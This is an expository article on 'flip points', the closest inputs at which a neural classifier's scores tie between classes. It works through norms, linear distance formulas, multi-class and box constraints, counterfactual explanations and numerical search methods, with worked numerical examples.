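# The closest flip point: measuring how far an input lies from a neural classifier's decision boundary

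## What a flip point is and why its distance is worth measuring

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank may use one to sort loan applicants into good and bad risks, and a hospital may use one to sort tumours into malignant and benign. Most classifiers score every class and pick the one with the highest score. A flip point is an input for which two classes tie for the highest score. The closest flip point to a given input is the one that takes the smallest change to reach, and the size of that change is the input's distance to the classifier's decision boundary. Roozbeh Yousefzadeh and Dianne O'Leary, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, coined the term in March 2019 in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, though researchers working on other problems had been looking for much the same point for years.

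### Scores, regions and boundaries

Two features are enough to see the whole arrangement. Suppose a classifier receives two measurements of a tumour, its size and the irregularity of its outline, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Every tumour is then a pair of numbers (an input vector) and also a point on a sheet of graph paper. Suppose the classifier computes:

- malignant score = 0.2 × size + 0.3 × irregularity
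- benign score = 4 − 0.1 × size − 0.1 × irregularity

A tumour at (4, 2) scores 1.4 for malignant and 3.4 for benign, so the answer is benign.

A neural network does the same job with far more arithmetic. In the doctoral thesis *Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods*, Yousefzadeh (2019) writes out the calculation layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes the sums through a fixed curve called the activation function. The last layer produces one score per class, often called a logit. Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed function from input vectors to scores.

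Many networks then apply softmax, which turns the scores $s_i$ into $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. These softmax scores are positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities, and people often read the largest as the model's confidence. For the tumour at (4, 2), the softmax score for benign is 0.88. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so a tie in the scores is also a tie in the softmax scores. A tie between two classes is always at one half if there are no other classes, but with three classes a tie for the highest score can be anywhere between a third and a half, depending on the third class's score.

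If we colour every point of the graph paper by the class that wins there, the coloured areas are the decision regions, and the line where they meet is the decision boundary. In the tumour example, the boundary is the straight line 0.3 × size + 0.4 × irregularity = 4, and the flip points are exactly the points on this line. A neural network's boundary can bend, and with thousands of features instead of two, it is a surface that nobody can plot. When there are more than two classes, two of them can also tie for second place inside the region of a third, but such a point is not a flip point because the tie does not affect which class wins.

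The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list of numbers, one per feature, that give how fast the score rises as each feature increases. For the malignant score above it is (0.2, 0.3), and for the benign score (−0.1, −0.1). The benign lead therefore shrinks by 0.3 for each extra unit of size and by 0.4 for each extra unit of irregularity. In this example the rates are the same everywhere on the sheet. In a neural network they vary from place to place, and Yousefzadeh points out that the output can be constant over vast regions and very steep in others. Training uses a different gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with its weights, while here the weights are fixed and only the input changes.

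### Three ways to measure a change

"Closest" means nothing until someone has decided how to measure the size of a change, and the rule for doing so is a norm. Three are in common use. The l2 norm is straight-line length, as a ruler on the graph paper would give it. The l1 norm adds up the changes in the separate features. The l-infinity norm counts only the largest single change and lets every other feature move up to the same amount for free. Starting from the tumour at (4, 2), where benign leads by 2.0, each norm picks out a different closest flip point:

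| Norm | What it measures | Closest flip point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | straight-line length | (6.4, 5.2) | 4 |
| l1 | sum of the changes | (4, 7) | 5 |
| l-infinity | largest single change | about (6.86, 4.86) | about 2.86 |

Under l1, the smallest change that reaches the boundary alters only irregularity, the feature that closes the gap fastest. Under l-infinity, it changes both features by the same amount. Under l2, it moves the input at a right angle to the boundary line. The closest flip point is where a shape growing around the input first touches the boundary. The shape is a disc for l2, a diamond for l1 and a square for l-infinity, and everything inside it belongs to the same class as the input.

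An input may have several closest flip points, but they are all equally far away, so the distance is still a single number. For example, an input at the exact centre of a round region is equally near to every point on the region's boundary under l2, so it has infinitely many closest flip points.

### The question the distance answers

The boundary distance is the smallest change to an input that leaves the model undecided. A small distance is a warning that the prediction could easily change, but the distance is also a guarantee. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) explain in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that no change smaller than this distance can alter the predicted class, whether the change is accidental noise or chosen by an adversary.

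Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had more everyday uses in mind. Input features are often measurements, which contain errors. If the size of the tumour is uncertain by more than the distance to the boundary, a doctor should know that the same tumour might be classified differently if measured again. In another of their examples, a bond court judge who sees the recommendation "release" could also learn which changes in the arrestee's features would have produced "detain". There the location of the closest flip point matters as much as its distance, because it shows which features would have to change.

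The output margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up, requires no search to compute, but it does not measure distance to the boundary. Multiplying both tumour scores by ten raises the benign lead at (4, 2) from 2 to 20 and the softmax score for benign from 0.88 to within a few billionths of 1. The boundary does not move, because tied scores remain tied, so the tumour is exactly as far from it as before. Elsayed and colleagues draw the same distinction between margins in output space and input space, noting that the output margin is easy to compute exactly even for deep networks, while the input margin is often of more practical interest.

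The distance is defined without reference to the true class, so an input can be far from the boundary and still be misclassified, as when the classifier places a malignant tumour deep inside the benign region. The distance measures how far the input can change before the model's answer does. Whether answers with larger distances are more likely to be correct has to be tested by experiment. The distance also depends on the units of the inputs. Recording size in millimetres instead of centimetres stretches that axis tenfold, which may change which point on the boundary is nearest.

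A flip point is defined as an input where the model is undecided, rather than one where its answer is different, because a model with continuous scores generally has no closest input with a different answer. For any input just across the boundary, another lies closer. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) raised this objection in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, their second paper on the subject, against earlier work on counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a decision to come out another way. The objection is mathematically correct but matters less in practice, since a search that stops just past the boundary gives nearly the same distance as one that stops on it. The advantage of using ties is that a closest one exists and a numerical method can search for it.

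### Where the idea came from

People were locating boundary points in small neural networks well before anyone called them flip points. Lee and Landgrebe (1993) worked on satellite images of farmland. One planned instrument was to record 192 spectral bands at every spot on the ground, and they wanted to reduce such inputs to the few combinations of bands that a classifier needs. Their *Feature Extraction and Classification Algorithms for High Dimensional Data* defines the decision boundary of a two-class network as the set of inputs for which its two outputs are equal. Flip points were later defined the same way.

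Starting from a trained network, they paired each correctly classified sample of one class with the nearest correctly classified sample of the other. The line joining the two must cross the boundary, so they moved along it until they were on the boundary or within a small threshold of it. There they estimated the direction at right angles to the boundary by making small numerical changes to the inputs. They used the directions from all the samples to identify which combinations of features matter for telling the classes apart, then retrained a smaller network on those alone. Lee and Landgrebe (1997) published a journal version, *Decision boundary feature extraction for neural networks*, and Woo and Lee (2017) applied the method to deep networks.

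Lee and Landgrebe found where the line between two samples crosses the boundary, but they did not look for the closest boundary point. Because the crossing lies on the boundary but is usually not the point nearest the sample, its distance from the sample can overstate the distance to the boundary but never understate it. This hardly mattered for their purpose, since they needed only the boundary's orientation.

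The search for the smallest change that alters a network's classification began with image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested the expectation that a network that recognises a photograph will also recognise every photograph that differs from it by an invisible amount. They looked for the smallest change, in the l2 norm, that makes the network give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values within their permitted range. They named the altered images adversarial examples. They described the exact computation as hard in general and used an approximation. *DeepFool* (2015), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, dropped the chosen label and defined an adversarial perturbation as the minimal change that alters the predicted class, whatever the new class may be.

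That second definition describes the route to the closest flip point across all rival classes. The first is equivalent when there are only two classes, and nearly so when there are more. With three or more, the nearest image that a network labels "ostrich" may lie on the border between ostrich and some third class, so it may not be a tie with the original class. The vocabulary of adversarial examples is now much more common than that of flip points, and research on the subject continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still traces the first observation of the phenomenon to the 2013 paper.

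The distance to the decision boundary also comes up in statistical learning theory. Older methods such as the support vector machine choose the boundary that stays as far as possible from the training data. The distance they maximise is called the margin, and in those models it can be calculated with a formula. Elsayed and colleagues wanted a similar measure for deep networks, so they defined the distance to the boundary as the smallest displacement of an input that produces a tie between class scores. They stated that computing this distance exactly is intractable for nonlinear scores and used an estimate instead.

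Yousefzadeh and O'Leary came from scientific computing and wanted to explain individual decisions. They acknowledged earlier work by Spangher and colleagues, who in 2018 had proposed "flip sets", the changes to an input that reverse a prediction, but only for linear classifiers like the one in the tumour example. In March 2019 Yousefzadeh and O'Leary defined the flip point for networks in general, with a separate closest flip point for each rival class. In August they wrote that finding exact points on the boundaries of deep models had so far been "considered an intractable problem", and set out to compute them.

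The claim is somewhat too broad, because it is easy to find a boundary point by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the line between them. Lee and Landgrebe searched along such lines in 1993, in work that the August paper does not cite, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also describe the search along a given direction as easy. The hard part is finding the closest boundary point, whose distance Elsayed and colleagues had called intractable to compute. The 2019 papers do not strictly remove that difficulty. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary acknowledge that the problem is nonconvex, meaning that a search can settle on one boundary point when a closer one exists elsewhere, and that they cannot be sure of having found the global minimum. They thought that general-purpose optimisation software would come close enough to be useful, and that earlier researchers had given up on direct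 computation too soon.

Other papers soon extended this work. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) introduced constrained flip points, for which only chosen features may change. *Deep learning interpretation* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020) presented a homotopy method, which solves an easy version of the problem and then deforms it step by step into the original. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) moved the search from an image's pixels to the features a network computes from them, where the optimisation problem becomes convex.

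Measuring the distance for a network takes four steps. The first is to define the problem by choosing the norm, the classes and the allowed changes to the input. The second is to solve it with a numerical search. The third is to check the result. Confirming that the point found is a tie is simple, and any such tie puts an upper limit on the distance, but showing that no closer one exists requires a proof. The fourth is to interpret the distance and the direction of the change, so that a user learns something about a prediction, a dataset or the features the model relies on.

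## Stating the problem: objective, constraints and choice of norm

The closest flip point is found by solving an optimisation problem based on the smallest change to the input that leaves the model undecided. The objective, or quantity to minimise, is the distance from the input. The main constraint, or condition a solution must meet, is that the model's output is tied between classes. Most of the difficulty comes from the constraints, because stating them carelessly can leave the problem with no solution.

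### Two classes

Write $x$ for the input and $\hat{x}$ for a candidate flip point. For a network with two classes, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary posed the problem

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_1(\hat{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $z_1$ is the softmax score of the first class, which is one half at a tie. We can also write the constraint as $g(\hat{x}) = 0$, where $g = s_1 - s_2$ is the score gap, the lead of the first class over the second before softmax. The solutions are the same, and the gap is easier to do algebra with.

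If the scores are continuous, the ties form a closed set, meaning that a sequence of ties can only converge to another tie. A model that has any flip points therefore has a closest one.

A tie is usually, but not always, a point where one class overtakes the other. Suppose the gap is $(a-1)^2(3-a)$ for a single feature $a$, and the input is at $a = 0$. The gap falls to zero at $a = 1$, rises again, and changes sign only at $a = 3$, so the closest tie is at distance 1 and the closest change of class is at distance 3. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary mention this case in a footnote and call it extremely unlikely, because the gradient of the score would have to be zero exactly at the tie.

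### The formula for linear scores

When every score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $s_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, no search is necessary. The gap between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$g(x) = (w_i - w_j) \cdot x + b_i - b_j.$$

Changing the input by $v$ changes the gap by $(w_i - w_j) \cdot v$, and to reach a tie this must cancel $g(x)$ exactly. The most that a change of a given size can move the gap is its size multiplied by the dual norm of the weight difference, written $\|w_i - w_j\|_*$. A change that reaches the tie must therefore have a size of at least $|g(x)|$ divided by the dual norm. Some change always achieves this minimum, so

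$$\text{distance} = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w_i - w_j\|_*}.$$

The dual norm depends on how we measure changes. For l2, it is the ordinary length of the weight difference. For l1, it is the largest entry, ignoring signs, because a fixed total change moves the gap most when it all goes into the feature that affects the gap most. For l-infinity, it is the sum of the entries, again ignoring signs, because every feature can move by the full amount at once. In the tumour example, the gap was 2 and the weight difference had entries of size 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing 2 by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 gives the l2, l1 and l-infinity distances found there.

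*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) derives the l2 case for a two-class model with score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ has length one. The closest boundary point is $x - (w \cdot x)\,w$, so the distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score, and the shortest path there is parallel to the weight vector $w$.

The formula also shows a trivial way that the distances could be made large. If the weights shrink while the constants stay the same, the boundary moves away without limit, until the model assigns every input to the same class. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) had to exclude this case in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* when they asked which linear model is most robust around a training point. They capped the distance from the origin to the surface where two classes tie, which equals the difference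 between the classes' constants divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

### What remains true for curved scores

A neural network's gap does not change at a fixed rate, so the formula is no longer exact. A related condition still holds at the solution, however. For the l2 norm and an input where $g(x) > 0$, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives

$$\hat{x} - x = -\mu \, \nabla g(\hat{x}), \qquad \mu > 0.$$

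The flip direction points opposite to the gradient of the score gap at the flip point, so it meets the boundary at a right angle. If it met the boundary at a slant, we could move the flip point slightly along the boundary and bring it closer to the input.

This condition uses the gradient at the flip point, which we do not know until we have solved the problem. We can compute the gradient at the input immediately, but when the boundary is curved, it may point in a different direction. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. For example, if an input lies one unit from the centre of a circular region of radius 3, the nearest point of the circle is 2 units away and the farthest is 4 units away, but both satisfy the condition because the lines to them meet the circle at right angles. The condition also assumes that the gradient at the flip point is not zero and that the tie is the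 only constraint restricting the answer. The second assumption can fail with three or more classes.

### More than two classes

Suppose that class $i$ wins at the input and we want the closest tie with a rival class $j$. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i(\hat{x}) = s_j(\hat{x}), \quad s_i(\hat{x}) \geq s_k(\hat{x}) \ \text{ for every other class } k.$$

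The inequality excludes points where the two classes tie but a third scores higher. Each rival class has its own problem, so a model with ten classes can give nine distances for a single input, and the smallest is the distance to the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested a handwritten 8 that their network had classified as a 3. The closest tie between 3 and 8 was at a distance of 0.16, between 3 and 5 at 0.56, and between 3 and 4 at 2.16.

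A small example shows what the inequality does. An input has two features, $a$ and $b$, and the model has three classes with these scores:

- class 1: $2$
- class 2: $3a + 4b - 3$
- class 3: $a$

At the input (0, 0) the scores are 2, −3 and 0, so the classifier predicts class 1. Class 1 leads class 2 by 5, and the weight difference has entries of size 3 and 4, so its l2 norm is also 5 and the linear formula gives an l2 distance of 5/5 = 1. The flip point is (0.6, 0.8), where classes 1 and 2 both score 2 and class 3 scores 0.6. The flip direction is parallel to (3, 4), as the gradient condition requires.

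For class 3, the formula gives a misleading answer. Classes 1 and 3 tie wherever $a = 2$, and the closest such point to the input is (2, 0), at distance 2. But class 2 has the highest score there, 3, so (2, 0) is not a flip point. On the line $a = 2$, class 1 scores at least as high as class 2 only when $b$ is −0.25 or lower. The closest flip point for class 3 is therefore (2, −0.25), at a distance of about 2.016, where all three classes score 2.

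| Rival class | Norm | Closest flip point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | l2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| 2 | l1 | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 |
| 2 | l-infinity | about (0.714, 0.714) | about 0.714 |
| 3 | l2 | (2, −0.25) | about 2.016 |
| 3 | l1 | (2, −0.25) | 2.25 |
| 3 | l-infinity | (2, b) for any b from −2 to −0.25 | 2 |

The gap between classes 1 and 3 depends only on $a$, so its gradient is not parallel to the direction from the input to (2, −0.25). The small step in $b$ keeps the score of class 2 from exceeding those of classes 1 and 3. Under l-infinity the distance stays at 2, because $b$ can change by up to 2 without increasing it, and a whole segment of points lies at that distance.

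The inequality is unnecessary if only the boundary distance is needed. That distance can be found by computing the nearest tie between class $i$ and each other class separately, ignoring the remaining classes, and taking the smallest distance. If a third class scored higher at the closest of these ties, it would already have tied with class $i$ at a point between there and the input, and that point would be closer. In the example, the distances without the inequality are 1 for class 2 and 2 for class 3, so the boundary distance is 1.

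### When a rival class has no closest flip point

In March 2019 Yousefzadeh and O'Leary wrote the condition on the other classes as a strict inequality, $s_i > s_k$. Under l2, the class 3 problem above then has no solution. The point (2, −0.25) no longer qualifies, because class 2 ties with the other two classes there. Points such as (2, −0.26) and (2, −0.251) do qualify, but there is always a closer one. In August Yousefzadeh and O'Leary required only that no other softmax score be greater. This weak inequality allows three-way ties, so a closest flip point exists whenever the two classes tie for first place at any point.

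Some pairs of classes never tie for the highest score. Consider a model that uses one feature, $a$, to sort loans into low, medium and high risk, with scores of $-a$, $1$ and $a$. The model predicts low risk when $a < -1$, high risk when $a > 1$, and medium risk in between. The low and high scores are equal only at $a = 0$, where the medium score is higher. A low-risk loan therefore has no flip point with high risk, and no distance to measure. For ten classes, each input has at most nine distances.

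A class's region can also consist of separate pieces. Suppose a classifier assigns class 1 to inputs below 1, class 2 to those from 1 to 2, class 1 again from 2 to 3, and class 3 above 3. For an input at 0, the closest tie between classes 1 and 3 is at 3, on the edge of the other piece of class 1 and beyond the class 2 region. In 2021 the flip-point formulation gained an optional condition that some path, straight or curved, must connect the input to the flip point without leaving the input's class. Under this condition, the input at 0 has no flip point with class 3.

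Adding the condition makes sense when studying the borders of one particular region, but it is unnecessary when asking how small an error could produce a tie with class 3, since a wrong measurement does not pass through the values in between. The condition makes no difference for the closest flip point across all rivals, because every input nearer than the boundary distance belongs to the original class, so the straight line to the flip point cannot leave that class.

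Regions split into separate pieces also seem to have been rare in the networks used for flip-point experiments. In August 2019 Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew a straight line between every pair of correctly classified ship images in a test set. Of these lines, 89% stayed inside the ship region, and chains of such lines connected every pair. However, the network was small and had only two classes, and lines between real images do not cover the whole input space.

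### Limits and categories

Without further constraints, the closest flip point may be an impossible input, such as an image with a pixel brighter than white. Box limits set a minimum and maximum value for each feature. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, suggest letting users set these limits, for example an income of at most 200,000. They also let users choose which features may change, so an audit can hold the others fixed.

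Adding limits on the input can increase the distance to the closest flip point but never reduce it. If $b$ may not exceed 0.5 in the three-class example, the closest flip point with class 2 moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0.5), and the l2 distance rises from 1 to about 1.12. The new flip direction is not parallel to (3, 4), because $b$ is held at its limit and $a$ must increase further to reach the tie. If neither feature may exceed 0.7, no permitted input ties the two classes. For their image networks, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary checked the pixel limits after the search and never found a violation.

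Categorical features need a different kind of constraint. A network usually receives a feature such as occupation as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the category. An unrestricted search can return fractional values, such as 0.4 for teacher and 0.6 for nurse. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary therefore required exactly one entry in each row to equal 1 for their model of the Adult Income data, a census dataset labelled by whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

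In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average (GPA), their law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and their race, coded as 0 or 1. They then searched for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would give an average predicted grade. This target differs from a tie between classes, but the problem is of the same kind. With no constraint on race, the search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Limiting race to the range from 0 to 1 would still have allowed fractions, so they ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result.

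### Scaling the features

The same experiment shows how much depends on the units. One student had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With race restricted to 0 or 1, Wachter and colleagues found these closest changes under three measures of distance:

| Measure of distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| l2 on the raw numbers | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| l2, scaled by each feature's standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
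| l1, scaled by each feature's median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

GPA covers a much narrower range than the exam score, so without scaling, a huge change in GPA counts as small, and the search returns a GPA far above the top of the usual four-point scale. Scaling each feature by its median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from their median, fixes this, and a few extreme values hardly affect the scale. Combined with the l1 norm, this scaling also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to explain to the person concerned. In this example, the student needs only an exam score of 34.9.

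Categorical features have no natural unit of distance. Mothilal and colleagues count any change of category as 1, and they acknowledge that this ignores how much harder it is to gain a degree than to change most other categories. In the Adult Income experiments, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary scaled the continuous features from 0 to 100 and the categories from 0 to 1. Changing a person's race turns one entry off and another on, which gives an l2 distance of about 1.41, the same as changing their age by 1.4 years or their working week by 1.7 hours. A search with these settings will therefore change categories readily. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary called their scaling "suboptimal but illustrative" and recommended that specialists in the application set the distance measure. Their advice is important because there is no mathematical reason to prefer one scaling to another, and distances computed under different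 scalings cannot be compared.

### Is the closest counterfactual ill-defined?

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary called the closest counterfactual ill-defined because the inputs belonging to another class form an open set, which does not include its own boundary, so none of them is closest to the original input. The same objection applies to DeepFool's smallest class-changing perturbation, which Wachter and colleagues treat as a counterfactual under another name.

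We can use the three-class example to test how much this matters. At $(0.6, 0.8)$ multiplied by $1 + \varepsilon$, slightly beyond the flip point, class 1 still scores 2, while class 2 scores $2 + 5\varepsilon$ and wins. The distance is $1 + \varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a counterfactual at distance 1.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ gives one at 1.0001. A smaller $\varepsilon$ always gives a closer counterfactual, consistent with the objection.

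But the distances have a greatest lower bound, or infimum, of 1, which is the boundary distance. The infimum equals the boundary distance for any model with continuous scores, as long as the closest tie is a real crossing, because no input nearer than the boundary has a different class and inputs just across the boundary come as near to it as we like. The objection therefore applies to the closest counterfactual as a point but not to its distance. Walker and colleagues avoid the problem by defining robustness as the infimum of the class-changing perturbations, which exists whether or not any single perturbation attains it.

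Researchers who work on counterfactuals know about the gap and work around it. Artelt and colleagues place the counterfactual on the boundary, admit that this is debatable, and suggest adding a tiny step if it has to cross. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, stretch the change by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$, as above. The oddest case is an input that is already on the boundary. If the model breaks ties in favour of one class, it assigns the input to that class. The input's distance to the nearest different answer is then zero, even though no other input is at distance zero. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) accepts approximate counterfactuals for this reason. The definition of a counterfactual as a minimal change that produces a different label is still in use, for instance in *Diversified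 and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026).

For some data, the counterfactual is better defined than the flip point. A model with three yes-or-no features has only eight possible inputs. If the model classifies any of them differently from the original input, a closest counterfactual exists. But an exact tie at any of the eight would be a coincidence, so the model may have no flip points. The tie formulation needs at least one feature that can vary continuously.

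The distinction between a true minimum and whatever a search finds is more important. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if it solves the minimisation problem and weak if it is just some input with a different label. If a counterfactual is strong, every input at a smaller distance has the original class. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) makes the same point by noting that any counterfactual within a given distance must lie in the shell between the boundary distance and that limit. A weak counterfactual doesn't guarantee that closer inputs keep the original class, and Günther and colleagues note that practical algorithms produce weak ones because they search only locally. A flip point found by local search has the same weakness, even though its definition is sound.

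### The objection to the penalty formula

A separate complaint concerns the formula that Wachter and colleagues used for their search. They looked for an input $x'$ whose score $f(x')$ equals a chosen target $y'$, by solving

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \ \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing the target. According to an objection from 2021, this formula is incomplete and its solution is infinite.

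Read in the order written, the formula is equivalent to minimising distance under an equality constraint, and it has a finite answer whenever the target is reachable. If $x'$ misses the target, the penalty grows without limit as $\lambda$ grows, so the inner maximum is infinite. If $x'$ hits the target, the penalty is zero and only the distance remains. The outer minimisation therefore picks the nearest input that hits the target. In one of their experiments, Wachter and colleagues asked what would give a patient a diabetes risk score of 0.5, which is the two-class flip-point problem with a scaled l1 norm. The open-set objection does not apply to this problem, since the inputs with a score of exactly 0.5 form a closed set.

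The formula does not give an exact answer after finitely many steps. Suppose the score is $f(x) = x$, the input is 0 and the target is 1. The best compromise between penalty and distance is then 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$, 0.95 with $\lambda = 10$ and 0.995 with $\lambda = 100$. Wachter and colleagues increased $\lambda$ until the result was close enough, and the diabetes counterfactuals they print have scores of 0.51. A search along the same direction would remove this small error.

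Wachter and colleagues solved their problem with Adam, a standard gradient-based method for training networks, which they started from several random points. The only feature they tried value by value was race. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary in August 2019 and *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* both mistakenly say that Wachter and colleagues tried out inputs one after another, which would be hopeless with many features.

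The complaint applies more strongly to formulas in which the penalty weight stays fixed. Mothilal and colleagues wanted to offer people several different counterfactuals, so they minimised a weighted sum of a penalty for the wrong class, the distance, and a term that rewards variety. Their penalty falls to zero only when the desired class has a softmax score of about 0.73, well past the boundary. They chose this penalty to get counterfactuals that are clearly in the new class without pushing the score to 1.

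An example with one feature and one counterfactual, where the variety term is constant, shows the effect. The input is 0, the tie is at 1, and the lead of the desired class is $x' - 1$. The search then minimises $\max(0,\, 2 - x')$ plus the weighted distance. If the weight is below 1, the minimum is at 2, twice as far from the input as the boundary is. If the weight is above 1, the minimum is at 0, so the search returns the input unchanged. No weight singles out the tie at 1. If a counterfactual from this method does change the class, its distance from the input is still an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, provided that both distances use the same measure.

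## Computing the point with constrained optimisation and homotopy

Standard optimisation software can search for the closest flip point if it can compute the network's scores and gradients at any input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried several such packages. They also wrote a slower homotopy method for inputs where the packages fail or return a flip point that is too far away.

### Why the search is difficult

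The formula for linear scores stops working with as few as two ReLUs. A ReLU is a common activation function that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the score gap between two classes is

$$g(a, b) = 2 - \text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(b)$$

and the input is (−1, 0), where the gap is 2. The boundary has three straight pieces: a horizontal one ($b = 2$) where $a$ is negative, a slanted one ($a + b = 2$) where both features are positive, and a vertical one ($a = 2$) where $b$ is negative.

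At the input, the gradient of the gap is zero. Small changes in $a$ have no effect because $a$ is negative, and $b$ is exactly at the kink of its ReLU, where software usually takes the slope to be 0. Increasing $b$ would close the gap, but the gradient does not show this. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) cites zero gradients like these as a reason that following the gradient can fail in ReLU networks.

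A search can also stop at either of two points on the boundary. Under l2, the nearest point on the horizontal piece is (−1, 2), at distance 2, and the nearest on the slanted piece is (0.5, 1.5), at distance 2.121. A small move along the boundary from either point increases the distance, so both are local minima, but only (−1, 2) is the closest flip point.

Which flip point a search finds depends on where it starts. Many solvers replace the constraint with its linear approximation at the current point, solve the resulting problem, and repeat. Starting from (−1, 0.1), the approximation is $b = 2$, which leads to (−1, 2). Starting from (0.1, 0.1), it is $a + b = 2$, which leads to (0.5, 1.5). Starting from the input, it is $2 = 0$, which has no solution.

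Deep networks add the problem of vanishing and exploding gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a product of one factor per layer. In a network with 12 hidden layers, factors of 0.1 would divide the gradient by a trillion, while factors of 3 would multiply it by more than 500,000. A solver using such gradients may take steps that are far too long or too short.

Softmax makes vanishing gradients worse. With two classes, the slope of the softmax score $z$ is the slope of the score gap multiplied by $z(1 - z)$, which is about 0.001 when $z = 0.999$. A straight-line estimate based on the softmax score would then overestimate how far the gap has to fall to reach a tie, giving about 500 instead of 6.9. Writing the constraint in terms of the score gap avoids this error.

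### General-purpose solvers

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used IPOPT, NLopt and MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox, and had the most success with interior-point methods, such as the one in IPOPT. These methods handle limits, such as the permitted range of a pixel, by adding a barrier term to the objective. The barrier grows without bound near a limit, which keeps the search within the permitted range. The solver gradually weakens the barrier so that the solution can approach the limit if necessary. It computes each step by solving a set of linear equations built from the first and second derivatives of the objective and constraints.

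These derivatives must exist and vary continuously, which is not true of ReLU networks, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used a smooth activation function. They computed the gradients exactly with the chain rule, much as training software does, and usually started the search at the input itself. The input does not satisfy the tie constraint, but it has distance zero and is often close to the solution.

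In August 2019 Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran the three packages and their homotopy method on a network that distinguished ships from planes. The algorithms almost always converged to the same point, and interior-point methods found a closer one for fewer than 5% of the images. This made Yousefzadeh and O'Leary confident that they had usually found the closest flip point. The agreement is encouraging, but solvers that start at the same input can all stop at the same local minimum. In the two-ReLU example, every solver that starts at (0.1, 0.1) and follows the straight-line approximation ends at (0.5, 1.5), so their agreement would not show that this point is the closest.

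A simpler method is to fix a direction and find the boundary along it by bisection, which repeatedly halves a line whose ends have different classes. Twenty rounds locate a boundary point to within about a millionth of the line's length, and the search needs no gradients once the direction is set. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary took the direction from the gradient at each image and searched along it for a tie between classes. On average, the distance to the tie was 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point they had found by optimisation. For 7% of the images, however, the line left the permitted range of pixel values before it reached the boundary. Bisection can also correct the answer of any solver that stops slightly past the boundary, by searching the line between that answer and the input.

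Rewriting a ReLU network can reduce the problems caused by its kinks. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, found that placing a ReLU network directly inside an optimisation problem can prevent convergence. One of their alternatives gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. The two-ReLU example has only four on-off patterns, and checking them all confirms that the closest tie is at distance 2. The number of patterns can double with each extra ReLU, and Yang and colleagues could obtain provably optimal solutions only for small problems.

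The other alternative splits each ReLU's input into positive and negative parts and requires at least one of them to be zero. This version can handle much larger networks but guarantees only a local minimum. In some of the paper's tests, it found better solutions and converged more consistently than the direct approach.

### Features that are categories

A solver that only follows gradients cannot keep the inputs that encode a categorical feature at exactly 0 or 1. In the Adult Income network, 101 of the 107 inputs encoded eight categorical features, whose values have far too many combinations to run a separate search for each.

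One way to handle this is branch-and-bound, which Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggested in March 2019 as an addition to an interior-point solver. The solver first lets the entries take fractional values. If it returns 0.4 for teacher and 0.6 for nurse, the method splits the problem in two, fixing the teacher entry at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other. Adding constraints cannot reduce the minimum distance, so the method can discard any branch whose minimum distance exceeds that of the best valid flip point found so far. This is safe only if the solver finds the true minimum for each branch. A local solver may overestimate that minimum, causing the method to discard the branch that contains the closest flip point.

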